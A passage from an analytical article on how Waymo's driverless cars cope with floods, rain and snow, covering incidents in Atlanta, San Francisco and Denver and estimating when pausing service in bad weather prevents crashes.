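A car with a detailed map could estimate the water's depth without measuring it directly. Still water is level, so if the map includes road heights, the height of the road at the water's edge is also the height of the water's surface. The car could then subtract the height of the road farther in to get the depth there. On a road that dips at 3%, the water is 45 cm deep 15 m from its edge. Moving water isn't perfectly level, and the edge may be hard to find at night, but the estimate would often be good enough to tell a puddle from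 a flood. Waymo updated its maps as part of its response, but the public accounts don't describe the changes.

### Atlanta and San Francisco

Waymo's interim remedy mostly changed where and when its cars could drive. The company said it was restricting service during intense rain and limiting access to places where flash floods might occur while it worked on further software safeguards. Such restrictions help only if they cover the right street at the right time. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In May, the company paused service there and in four Texas cities.

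In San Francisco, the cars mostly caused trouble by stopping and getting in the way. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that during heavy rain on 18 November, one car blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Videos also showed a car standing in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, and another that stopped in the road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

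Engadget describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, which could refer to two very different faults. A car may stall because it went in too deep, or it may be too cautious and stop at water that others are driving through. Unnecessary stops would probably increase if Waymo made its cars more cautious about entering water after the recall. The public reports don't show which fault occurred, and both may have.

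A driverless car normally reaches a minimal risk condition by stopping, but stopping in rising water can put the passenger in more danger. The car has to stop before it reaches the water, or drive out if the water is still shallow.

Waymo handled the next storm differently, announcing on Sunday, 22 November, that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

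Waymo was also keeping its cars off freeways by then, for reasons unrelated to weather. California had barred them from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state. It said none of the incidents had caused a collision or injury.

### What Denver's crash record shows so far

Waymo had 60 cars in Denver by mid-November, when city officials briefed a council committee. Denver7 reports that police had by then responded to four crashes involving the cars. Nobody was hurt, Waymo was not at fault in any of them, and three were hit-and-runs by other drivers.

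That is a good start, but it is too little driving to prove much. If the Denver cars matched the Waymo average of about 137 miles a day each, they covered roughly 600,000 miles between the opening and the briefing. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers elsewhere is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about two injury crashes over the same distance and have about a 10% chance of having none.

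In other incidents, one car drove into a farmers' market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, and others drove into active paving work, including wet asphalt. Months earlier, Nathir Rawashdeh of Michigan Technological University had told the Star Tribune that a self-driving car might not read a sign warning of freshly poured concrete. Few training recordings contain surfaces like freshly laid asphalt or concrete.

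### What 68% fewer crashes can't show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, CBS News reports in *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. The study used Waymo's data and counted crashes reported to the police, according to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver*. Clubic reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which probably comes from the same study.

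Waymo suspends service in storms while people keep driving, but in warm cities this can't explain much of the difference in crash rates. If 2% of human driving in those cities happened in weather bad enough for Waymo to stop, and people crashed three times as often in it, leaving out that weather would lower the human crash rate by about 4%. Waymo's advantage would then shrink from 68% to 67%.

The finding's main limitation is that, like Waymo's own mileage, it comes from places with almost no snow, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a Denver street in January.

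An overall average could hide a serious problem even when the statistics include winter driving. Suppose that 5% of the miles in a northern city are on snow or ice, where people crash twice as often as on clear roads. If Waymo keeps its 68% lower crash rate on clear roads but crashes three times as often as people on snow or ice, it will still have 42% fewer crashes than people over the same miles in a year.

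Waymo would therefore need to report its snowy miles separately. To show with 95% confidence that its injury rate on snow is below 3.77 per million miles, the ordinary human rate, it would need about 800,000 miles on snow without an injury crash. Sixty cars would need about 97 snowy days to drive that far, which could easily take several winters in Denver, while 500 cars would need about 12. Miles with a specialist at the wheel could count too, if Waymo reported each time the specialist prevented a crash.

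### Is stopping the service the safest choice?

Pausing service is often sensible, and human drivers are also advised to stay off icy roads. Many can't because they have to get to work, but Waymo can take its whole fleet off the road at once.

But a company has to pause service in time. In San Francisco, the first pause came after cars had blocked flooded streets, while the second began before the storm. Forecasters can usually predict heavy rain or snow a day ahead, so a company can plan for it. But black ice can form on a single bridge on a clear night when no storm is forecast. To avoid all black ice, Waymo would have to stop service on every freezing night that followed a wet day, which in Denver could mean closing for much of the winter.

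A late pause can also create hazards. Because the cars run similar software, one storm may stop many of them at about the same time. Waymo's cars blocked traffic this way in San Francisco's fog in 2023 and during a power cut in December 2025. The danger would be greater on an icy street, because drivers who came across a stopped car would need far more room to brake.

The passengers may be no safer, either. Let w be the crash rate of the driverless cars in a particular kind of weather, h the rate of human drivers, and s the share of passengers who travel with a human driver instead. If their trips are the same length, a pause prevents crashes only if

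w > s·h

If half of the passengers stay at home and the rest take an ordinary taxi, pausing the service makes sense when the driverless cars would crash more than half as often as human drivers. In moderate rain, Waymo's cars may well keep most of their usual advantage, so a pause could cause more crashes than it prevents. On ice, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how the cars' crash rate compares with that of human drivers, which is a good reason to pause until the company has measured it.

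The effect of suspending service in bad weather depends on the city. In May 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week in ten cities, or an average of about 7,000 a day in each, so a day's pause in one city affects thousands of people. Waymo says riders need reliable transport most in winter. Riders in Denver could probably tolerate a few closures lasting hours or days each winter. In Fairbanks, a service that stopped whenever there was snow on the ground would be closed for about half the year.
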